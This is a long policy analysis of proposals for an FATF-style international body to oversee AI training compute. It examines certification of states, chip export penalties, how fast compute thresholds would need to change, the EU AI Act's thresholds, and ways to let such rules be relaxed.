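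Any fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and regulators who wanted to keep covering models of that ability would have to lower the threshold. But Ansari notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, a sixteenfold increase in two years, so regulators who wanted to cover only the few leading developers would have to raise it.

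Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on what the rule is for. Egan and Heim want governments and industry to review the threshold regularly. They would lower it as training became more efficient, but would also consider raising it if society became better at coping with the risks.

### An organisation that certifies states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states' regulation of AI and leave national regulators to oversee companies. They call this approach jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would not cover military or intelligence systems.

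One reason for this division of work is secrecy. An inspector who learned how a leading company trains its models could pass the method to a rival company or government. If the company's own government inspected it, the IAIO would need to know less. Ordinary evaluations could still reveal sensitive information, and so could the standards if they described dangerous techniques.

The International AI Organization (IAIO) would work with national regulators to write minimum standards, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. It would also be expected to assess results, much as the FATF does with its 11 Immediate Outcomes.

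They leave the content of the standards open but sketch one possibility, in which states would require three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need one for any model above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations. Before training, they would tell the regulator about the data, the methods and the hardware, and they or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
- A company that trained models above a certain amount of compute would need one for itself. It would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had followed the rules in the past.
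- Data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips, would need one too. Their operators would account for every chip they bought, refuse service to unlicensed companies and report customers who were training the most advanced models.

The two example figures fit together fairly well, since 1,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

Members would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. Taken literally, this rule could shut a carmaker out of foreign markets for using a model from an uncertified country to write part of its braking software, even if the cars were safe. Customs officers can't tell which model wrote a piece of code, and the authors accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

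Members could also refuse to export specialised chips to uncertified states. This is easier to enforce because there are fewer sellers and the goods are physical. According to the proposal, certification would be necessary for buying chips but probably not sufficient. The United States could still refuse to sell to a certified rival, so rivals would have less reason to seek certification.

The IAIO would monitor companies directly for small states that asked it to. Their governments would still have to impose any penalties, but they wouldn't need to build their own technical agencies. The FATF doesn't monitor banks for governments. If it did, a country the size of Vanuatu could avoid some of the fixed costs that make the financial rules expensive for small states.

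The authors are less certain who should run the organisation. They think an independent non-profit body or a public-private partnership might work better than a UN agency, because the permanent members of the UN Security Council have different interests in AI. They also suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

Governments of leading AI states might not want to explain the technical reasons for a standard. One proposal is that the IAIO could consider a standard that a state recommended without giving its reasons. This would protect secrets, but the other members would have to decide on the standard without being able to judge whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

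Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's record as a reason for optimism. They report that 76% of countries complied with its Recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. These figures don't show whether crime fell, and the FATF's critics could accept them, since they also believe that it gets countries to adopt its rules. The paper's aviation evidence is better because it counts accidents, which fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years, which may explain some of the decline.

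### Making enforcement a condition of certification

International agreements often fail because nobody wants to punish the countries that break them. Suppose an agreement has 20 members and one country outside it refuses to regulate AI. A member that bars the country's goods loses 5 units of trade, while the added pressure on the country brings each of the 20 members a benefit of 1. The members together gain 20 from the ban, but the one that imposes it gains 1 and loses 5, so each would do better to leave the ban to another member.

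Trager and colleagues would deal with this by making enforcement a requirement for certification. After a preparation period, every member would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. A member that refused would lose its certificate, and the others would then have to restrict trade with it too. If access to their markets is worth 40 to that member, it will prefer to impose the restrictions and lose 4.

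The paper argues that this reverses the usual collective-action problem, in which states have to organise to punish an offender. Under the proposal, punishment would follow from laws that members had already passed, and states would have to organise to stop it. The FATF, by contrast, leaves most of the punishment to banks and investors.

The arrangement still depends on the size of the market inside it, as the paper acknowledges. If 37 of the 40 units come from trade with one very large member and that member leaves, the other markets are worth only 3. A remaining member would then rather lose its certificate than bear the cost of enforcing, which is 4. Once it stopped enforcing, the certificate would be worth less to everyone else, and more members might follow. The paper also expects this version to need more political will at the start than one that only asks states to enforce.

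The other problem is that somebody still has to withdraw the certificate. That would be easy enough with a small country, but withdrawing it from the United States or China would oblige every other member to restrict trade with one of its largest partners. Knowing this, members might prefer to find that the country had complied. FATF members had much less at stake after the American ownership exemption of 2025, and they still left the United States' good rating unchanged until its next evaluation. The automatic penalty would probably work best against countries whose trade the others could do without.

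In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could start the regime and use their trade policies to draw in the others. This would make it easier to agree on the first standards, but most states would join under rules they had not helped to write, as most of the FATF's wider network did.

### What other proposals take from the FATF

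The idea of copying the FATF comes largely from one small group of researchers. Trager also co-wrote the papers by Ho and colleagues and by Heim and colleagues, and Heim co-wrote three of the four early papers on the subject. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the model than independent agreement would be.

Ho and colleagues describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help states carry them out and perhaps monitor compliance. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could also review each government's regulation, as the FATF does, or send inspectors into large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

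The paper also suggests that the organisation could attract members by offering access to AI technology or compute, and notes that many states adopt FATF standards because they believe it is in their interest. Critics take a harsher view of the FATF, but this account is probably true of some countries. The paper's greater concerns are whether the organisation could write standards quickly enough, and whether it could limit itself to dangerous systems when billions of people already use AI.

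Egan and Heim propose rules for cloud companies based on those that banks follow. A cloud company would have to identify any customer whose use of compute approached the threshold, find out who owned the customer and ask what the compute was for. The company might receive a first warning when the customer reached 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. If the customer passed the threshold without completing the checks, the company would cut off the customer's access. It would also report high-risk customers to the government.

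One possible sign of high risk on their list is that the customer comes from a country on the FATF's black list. A government that adopted this idea would use the FATF's judgement about money laundering to help decide who needed closer scrutiny before training an AI model. The two risks are largely unrelated, though a country that hides who owns companies could hinder investigators of both.

Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect their scheme to cost far less, because only a handful of models would have crossed its threshold in 2023, and anyone who can spend tens of millions of dollars on training can afford an identity check. This argument is convincing as long as the threshold stays high.

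When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers avoided the reports by splitting their deposits into smaller amounts. An AI developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult if the reporting threshold were slightly above the compute used to train current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten companies with enough chips and make their machines work together.

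Shell companies could be a bigger problem. Egan and Heim hoped that the American ownership register, then due to open in January 2024, would help reveal who was behind a customer. The United States exempted American firms from the register in 2025, so cloud companies have since had to find the owners of an American customer in some other way.

Their paper mentions the FATF only briefly. They suggest that a similar intergovernmental organisation could share information about risks and align national rules, after the United States had persuaded other countries with large data centres to take part. They would start with diplomacy but note that the threat of withholding American chips could ultimately enforce the rules. Heim and colleagues take up both ideas and compare access to chips with access to the American banking system, which they say depends on compliance with FATF standards. American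 law does not tie access to compliance that strictly, even for grey-listed countries.

They also doubt whether the model would work as well for AI. They argue that most governments want to fight organised crime, but some might offer weak AI rules to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because some states also have a financial motive to tolerate money laundering, which is one reason the FATF exists.

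They also worry that restricting chip exports could hurt the American chip industry, and that the threat of doing so would work only while the United States and its partners stayed ahead in chips. Countries such as India, Japan and the United Kingdom were already planning more computing capacity of their own, which could make them less interested in common rules.

The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, has published a different argument for the FATF model. In May 2023 the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar sees the FATF as an example of how a G7 project can spread, since the G7 founded it and China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia later joined. He compares national AI safety institutes with financial intelligence units, and recommends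 regional bodies that would adapt the standard to local risks.

Only Shankar mentions that critics have accused the FATF system of "generating too many requirements", the central complaint here, and of responding slowly to new kinds of crime. He doubts that the grey and black lists would transfer easily to AI. Governments might limit a listed country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, but he thinks the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. He doesn't say how an AI body could keep its own requirements from multiplying.

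### Newer treaties and the tools they need

Several later proposals rely more on inspecting hardware than on governments reviewing one another. The 2025 draft agreement to prevent superintelligence is among the strictest. Its members would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories made them, and give inspectors continuing physical access to check what they were being used for. Members would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and could impose sanctions and visa bans on countries that broke the rules.

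Milder proposals also draw on the IAEA's nuclear inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would help align national rules. States could later let its auditors into their data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, with identity checks on cloud customers, and calls compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an inspection regime that would attest to how much compute a developer used and whether the model had passed safety evaluations. Like the IAEA, the inspecting body would have no export controls of its own, so penalties would depend on outside governments.

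Compute treaties need tools that don't exist yet. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least developed. For example, a chip that securely counts its own operations might take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If work had started in April 2026, when he published, such chips would become common between late 2031 and early 2034. Current rules rely on developers to report their own compute.

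Experts could review governments sooner, since reading a law and interviewing a regulator don't require new chips. But if the regulator couldn't verify a company's figures, the reviewers couldn't either, and they could assess little besides the regulator's procedures.

The FATF may be a better model for overseeing how people use AI than how companies train it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares financial monitoring, drug-safety reporting and aviation-safety reporting as models for overseeing AI already in use, and finds the FATF regime the closest in structure. Training the largest AI models involves a few very large facilities, so an arms-control model suits it, but use involves huge numbers of small transactions through intermediaries. A customer refused by a provider in one country can also look for another abroad. According to the paper, the FATF, its mutual evaluations and co-operation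 among financial intelligence units have kept the financial rules workable despite the same problem.

Some newer approaches would support or compare states without threatening them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization, and includes technical help and development funds for poorer countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries in tiers. Its criteria for international participation include belonging to an AI safety body, signing a joint statement, taking part in joint evaluations and hosting a summit. These are easy to count, but a country could meet them all while barely regulating its own companies. The grades come from a study, not an agreement among governments, so a low grade doesn't by itself oblige anyone to restrict trade.

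### Governments and laboratories in late 2026

In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals for governing compute as still conceptual or in early negotiation. Governments and AI companies have since made several new commitments, but the best-known ones do not create a body that grades states.

Six American technology companies and President Trump signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and concerns the companies' own conduct. It does not address whether the American government regulates those companies properly, which an organisation like the IAIO would examine.

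Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to host outside evaluators, as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). They may learn far more about a company's models than a visiting team of foreign officials could. But their findings would concern one company and would not affect any country's rating.

After a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China said they would discuss the risks and benefits of AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* (2026) gives the Chinese account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the two sides would meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026),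 a Greek article from two days later, reports that the White House had given no starting date for the channel and that it was unclear which incidents and what information it would cover.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is the closest the dialogue comes to the IAIO, since Trager and colleagues wanted governments to start by agreeing on minimum standards and model evaluations. But exchanging practices does not commit either government to follow them, and these announcements do not provide for grades or penalties.

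Even the incident channel would require some domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other. Other experts expected the channel to handle emergencies, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their current relationship.

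## Whether a compute oversight body would escalate in the same way

No international body yet grades states on how they oversee compute, so a comparison with the FATF has to rely on proposals, existing laws and the technology itself. These suggest that a compute body would face more pressure to widen its rules than the FATF does, because progress in AI keeps changing what a compute threshold covers. It would also face more pressure to relax them, because the costs would fall first on a few rich companies that know how to lobby.

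### Who would write and grade

The first of the critics' five premises is that one body both writes the standard and grades states against it. This would be true under most of the proposals. The IAIO that Trager and colleagues propose would do both, as would the Coalition Technical Body in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would check how members use their chips and propose changes to the technical rules.

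Any of the FATF's 40 or so members can block a change. But under the draft agreement, the United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, and either could veto any decision by the technical body. Other countries would have to follow the rules without being able to write or block them.

A compute standard could start out much simpler than the FATF's, since a single compute threshold can determine which training runs it covers. But the duties attached to those runs, such as security checks and risk assessments, could multiply without anyone changing the threshold, much as the criteria under the FATF's Recommendation 15 went from two to 11.

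Hiring outside graders would probably not help much, since they would still apply the body's standard, as the IMF does for the FATF. A better safeguard would be to give people outside government a say in the rules. Trager and colleagues want technical experts and civil-society groups on the IAIO's board, alongside states with and without leading AI companies. The FATF's plenary has no experts or civil-society groups as members. Safety researchers on the board might well vote for more rules, but the board would also be more likely to hear from a university that could no longer buy chips.

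### Losing chips or customers

The second premise requires the penalties to exceed the cost of complying, and whether they would depends on the country. Most countries have no data centre that could train a leading model, so complying would cost them little. They would need a short law and a few officials, or could ask the IAIO to do the monitoring. Even a mild threat would make them sign. The harm would be small too, although a licensing law would be of little use in a country with nothing to license. Nauru's banking rules were of little use for the same reason, since they covered banks it didn't have.

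The strongest states could refuse to comply. The United States dropped its company-ownership register despite the FATF's standards, and a compute oversight body would find it even harder to threaten the country whose companies design most of the advanced chips. China is building its own chip industry, partly because of American export controls.

Countries in between, such as India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, would face the most pressure because they have or want large data centres but depend on foreign chips. Losing access to those chips could do them more harm than a grey-listing. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist any system that gives chip-producing states so much power over them.

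A ban on chip exports would work slowly, however. When the FATF lists a country, foreign banks can close accounts within weeks, whereas a country that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting restrictions might stockpile chips, and that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A country under a ban could therefore keep using advanced AI if it could get the models.

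Remote disablement would make the penalty immediate. Chips would need regular electronic permission to keep working, and the issuer could withhold it. Ansari judges that the technology still needs research and that political acceptance is speculative, because few governments would let foreigners switch off their data centres.

Narrower penalties would weaken the second premise. If a state failed to license large training runs, members could refuse to sell it enough chips for such runs but still supply a few hundred to a hospital or university. Exporters would have to track the total, since 100 orders of 1,000 chips would be enough for a very large run. And a government determined to host unregulated developers might accept a penalty this mild.

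### A threshold after four years

The third premise, that the standard keeps growing, looks stronger for compute than for money laundering. The FATF can leave a Recommendation unchanged for ten years, but a fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient.

Suppose regulators want to license every model as capable as those that take 10²⁶ operations today. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs

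*Cₜ = 10²⁶ / gᵗ*

If the requirement falls 3-fold each year, after four years it is 10²⁶ / 81, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If it falls 6-fold each year, it is 10²⁶ / 1,296, or about 7.7 × 10²².

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after four years | Today's chips for a 29-day run | Rough cost of the run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | $49 million |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | $600,000 |
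| 6-fold | 7.7 × 10²² | 77 | $38,000 |
| 9-fold | 1.5 × 10²² | 15 | $7,400 |

The costs assume that a chip rents for $2 an hour today and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. At today's rent, a 10²⁶ run costs about $139 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 30% a year for leading AI chips in 2024. That estimate is for purchase prices, and a shortage could keep rents high for a year or two whatever the trend.

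To keep covering the same capability, the body would have to lower its threshold every year. It might begin by supervising a dozen companies and, if the threshold fell 3-fold a year, end up supervising any firm or university department that could spend $600,000. If the threshold fell 6-fold a year, the body would have to supervise wealthy hobbyists as well.

Keeping the threshold at 10²⁶ would also bring more developers under supervision, because the price of such a run would fall from $139 million to $49 million. But the body would cover less of the danger, because anyone with $600,000 could obtain the capability that originally worried regulators while staying far below the threshold.

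### How fast the compute requirement falls

Nobody knows the rate well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

*capability = k · log(training compute) + b*

where *k* is how strongly capability responds to compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Llama models from the technology company Meta. Models in the same family share their algorithms and data, so the differences between them should come mostly from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

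*e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6*

However, each family contains only four models, and the three families give central estimates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones gave an estimate of 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. After four years at 60-fold, a single chip would do in about five hours what now takes 100,000 chips a month, so the top of that range is hard to believe as a lasting trend.

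Even the middle estimates may be too high for small developers, because many of the best new methods help mainly in very large training runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), frontier developers have gained by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers have gained at a pace closer to that of hardware. In four years, the 77-chip run in the table may therefore still fall well short of the 2026 frontier. If so, the body could lower its threshold more slowly than the simple formula implies.

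A limit on compute could itself change the trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stops rising if compute stays fixed. A cap would then work better than the table suggests. But the paper also notes that researchers facing a long-term limit might focus on methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, the body would be encouraging research that undermines its threshold.

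### Following the leaders instead

A compute threshold can also rise with the technology. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends using such a threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that continued for four more years, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to rise to between 2.6 × 10²⁸ and 6.3 × 10²⁸ to keep covering the same number of leading developers. That is several hundred thousand times higher than the threshold would be if it tracked a fixed capability and the compute needed for that capability fell 6-fold a year.

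Under this approach, the third premise would largely no longer hold, because the number of regulated developers would stay about the same. As older capabilities spread to smaller developers, governments would manage the risks mainly by other means and lower the threshold only as a last resort. Part of the reasoning is that society adapts. For example, a model that can find flaws in hospital software is less dangerous once hospitals have fixed those flaws.

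This is sensible if the worst dangers come from new capabilities that nobody has prepared for, but it is harder to accept for a body that exists to prevent a catastrophe. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would be just as dangerous after dropping to 200th place in the rankings, unless vaccines or other defences had improved.

The threshold could rise automatically if it were set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues point out that leading companies could then influence it through what they disclose. For example, a company that announced a huge run might lift the threshold above the compute used to train the next model it planned to release.

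Whichever way the threshold moved, it would be hard to keep national laws up to date. FATF members generally have three years to put a revision into effect. If the compute requirement fell 3-fold a year, a threshold that was right when the body adopted it would be 27 times too high after three years, or 216 times too high if the requirement fell 6-fold a year. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, analyse how such thresholds work in the EU and the United States. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, they want regulators to revise the thresholds as often as "every couple of months".

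Hardly any parliament could legislate that often, so members would probably have to pass laws that adopt whatever threshold the body sets. Their legislatures would then have no chance to resist an increase in scope. A sensible safeguard would be to let the body move the threshold only within a fixed range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, and require new national laws for anything outside it.

### From training runs to researchers

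Lowering the threshold is only one way the standard could grow. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that favours a halt to advanced AI development, describes several others. If developers learned to spread one training run across many small clusters, governments might limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. If researchers kept finding more efficient methods, governments might restrict the research, keep track of the researchers and interview them regularly about their work. If somebody trained a dangerous model anyway, governments would have to monitor the much larger number of chips that could run it.

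Each of these steps closes a real gap left by the one before. The FATF's standard grew in the same way when launderers turned from banks to lawyers and estate agents. But the FATF took more than a decade to extend its rules from banks to estate agents, and its rules on banks didn't depend on interviewing economists.

Known loopholes would add to the pressure to expand the rules. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model below the threshold that performs nearly as well. The obvious fix is to count the teacher's compute too, but regulators would then need rules for how to count it and for models that learn from several teachers or from a teacher in another country.

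The proposals also start from lower thresholds than national laws do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists suggested thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, the highest of which only matches the EU's. A single modern chip could perform 10²¹ operations in about a month. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴, monitor those above 10²², and limit further training of existing models to 10²³.

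It would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because few individuals own that much computing power. At about $30,000 each, 16 chips cost $480,000. If a dollar bought 30% more computing power each year, the same amount would cost about $170,000 after four years. The limit would then apply to many more owners, even if nobody amended it.

Some of this is catching up in the sense used earlier, because the body would be trying to cover the same danger, but it would still broaden the rules to cover more people. The third premise therefore seems likely to hold for a treaty that aims to stop a particular capability from spreading, and less likely to hold for a certification scheme that monitors a fixed number of leading developers.

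### Weighing a catastrophe

The fourth premise is that no step in the process weighs a rule's local costs against its local benefits. A defender could reply that a local comparison makes no sense for AI, when the harm could reach everyone. The draft agreement opens with the fear that superintelligence would kill all people.

Suppose a rule costs a country $2 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of such a disaster by one in a million. If we value each of the world's eight billion lives at $1 million, the disaster would cost $8 quadrillion, and the rule is worth $8 billion a year. In general, it is worth having if

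*Δp · L > C*

where *Δp* is the reduction in the chance of disaster, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost. A country with 1% of the world's people gets only $80 million of that benefit, so its government would refuse the rule if it looked only at its own balance. This is the same problem as with money laundering, but with much more at stake, and it is a good argument for overriding local balances.

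If the rule instead reduces the chance by one in ten million, the benefit falls to $800 million and no longer justifies the $2 billion cost. Nobody can tell one in a million from one in ten million here, and with so large a loss, a small change to a guess can justify almost any rule or defeat it. The size of the danger is a reason to care less about whether each country benefits on balance, but it also makes it easy for a body never to check whether the world as a whole does.

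Ansari cites a warning from researchers that governments would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects if they simply lowered thresholds to block attacks with small models. Delays to useful AI, in medicine for example, would also lead to deaths, and the victims would not know that a delay was responsible.

Defenders can also point out that some mistakes are permanent, whereas a government that misses one money launderer can still catch the next. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to other governments that every copy is gone, because software is so easy to copy. He rates continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, but a state's refusal of inspections as reversible. On this view, governments should prefer rules that are too strict to rules that are too lax, because they can loosen strict rules later.

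The argument for adopting strict rules as a precaution works only if governments can correct them later. If the body punished every state that relaxed a rule, strict rules would be hard to reverse too, and governments would have less reason to accept them. People who want strict compute rules soon therefore have their own reason to want a reliable way to loosen them.

### Counting chips and preventing disasters

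A compute body could measure compliance better than the FATF can. Besides counting chips, it could estimate a company's training compute from the hardware used or from the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. Governments would still have to get honest figures.

The benefit of compute oversight would be hard to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can work from a long record of accidents. If no AI disaster occurs, supporters and critics will disagree about whether the rules prevented one or there was never much danger. An oversight body may therefore end up grading states on what it can count, such as registered chips and issued licences, as the FATF grades them on convictions.

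Evaluations can provide some evidence about risk without a disaster. Erben and colleagues suggest that if tests of the models above a threshold keep finding little risk, regulators should raise the threshold. A compute body could adopt that as a rule, and publish the cost and expected reduction in risk of each new duty. The tests would have to be good, since a model may do something in use that nobody thought to test for. Developers may also have made a model safe only because they knew they would have to submit it. Even so, a government could cite a record of 50 uneventful evaluations when it asked for a looser rule.

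### Thresholds in existing law

The fifth premise is that a state could not relax its rules without a penalty. Whether that holds depends partly on how the law treats thresholds. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to update its threshold as technology develops, through delegated acts that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Act allows the threshold to be raised or lowered, and Ansari notes that it contains no automatic formula. The threshold has no expiry date, but the Commission's power to issue these acts lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews itself unless Parliament or the governments oppose it.

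Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the lower figure would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for the same increase, if possible before the duties began in August 2025.

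The threshold was still 10²⁵ operations in May 2026, when *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argued for wider coverage by another route. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can impose the extra duties on a model because of its capabilities or impact, however much compute it used, so the EU's rules can cover more models without a lower threshold.

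The Commission has raised a different threshold, which its guidelines use as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. That status brings lighter duties. The draft set the threshold at 10²² operations and the final version at 10²³, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reported. The Commission published the final version on 18 July 2025 after a consultation, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. Because the lower number never took effect, the change shows only that officials will loosen a proposal when people object. It is little evidence of how they treat rules already in force.

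California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same 10²⁶ figure as the revoked American order. Under the law, a state department recommends each year whether to change the definition, but the legislature decides.

American export controls on ordinary computers are a better precedent for raising a compute threshold. In 1996, companies needed a licence to sell computers that could perform more than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Computers got faster, manufacturers complained, and by 2002 the government had raised the limit 27-fold, to 190,000 million. The US Government Accountability Office objected that year that the government had not analysed the effects on security thoroughly enough, so the costs and benefits were not properly weighed in this case either.

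These examples suggest that the politics of compute differ from those of money laundering. Bank customers seldom organise against identity checks, while chip makers and AI companies have lobbyists. That should make the rules easier to relax as long as they cover mainly large companies. If the threshold fell far enough to cover universities and small firms, the largest companies might stop objecting, since they could afford the paperwork and some of their competitors could not.

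An international body could take away the freedom governments have now. If the IAIO had adopted the EU's threshold as its minimum standard and the Commission had then followed its experts' advice, all 27 member states would have fallen below the standard. They could have lost their certificates for a change the experts thought would improve supervision. The fifth premise would then hold for compute much as it does for the FATF.

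### Rules that would allow relaxation

The draft agreement already contains one useful idea, an expiry date for emergency changes. Its Director-General could change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This power would nearly always be used to tighten rules, because it is hard to see how a delay in loosening one could endanger security. But the expiry date would prevent an emergency rule from becoming permanent through inaction.

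The same idea could apply to ordinary rules. The FATF's consensus rule protects existing duties, but if a duty expired every four years unless members renewed it by consensus, one member could end it by refusing. For a body meant to prevent disasters, that would give too much power to whichever state most wanted to be free of the rules. Members could instead renew by a large majority, or let an expired threshold return to its previous level, so that a body that had lowered its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would go back to 10²⁶ rather than have no threshold.

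Regular reviews would help only if they could either raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year, covering how many models the threshold captures, what recent models can do and how fast efficiency is improving. They also want regulators to consider the effects on the market. Regulators should announce likely changes in advance, they argue, because a training run typically takes two to six months and the rules could otherwise change partway through one. An international body could add an estimate of the cost to each group of countries, along the lines of ICAO's forms for new aviation standards. Companies would exaggerate their costs, so someone independent would have to check the figures.

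The body could also require its reviewers to look for excessive rules. On country visits, they would have to report any requirement that cost a lot and had produced no useful information, and the body would have to respond publicly. Reviewers who spend their careers enforcing such rules may not look very hard, so it would help to include a few people from universities or smaller companies who have no stake in the result.

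Appeals would protect a state that had already relaxed a rule. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. If the Commission has designated a model below the threshold, the company can ask for a new assessment after six months. A compute body could give states a similar right, with appeals heard by a panel that took no part in the original grading. The FATF accepts only evidence that the risk is low, but under this system a state would keep its certificate if it could show that a narrower rule controlled the danger about as well, or that the old rule's burdens had far outweighed its benefits.

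Caution about relaxing compute rules would still be reasonable. If a compute body raised its threshold for a year and a developer trained a dangerous model in that time, restoring the old threshold wouldn't remove the model, whereas a country that drops a company-ownership register can collect the information again at some expense. The body could reduce this risk by relaxing in stages. Developers between the old and new thresholds would no longer need a licence but would still have to report their training runs in advance, so a regulator could ask about anything alarming before the training began.
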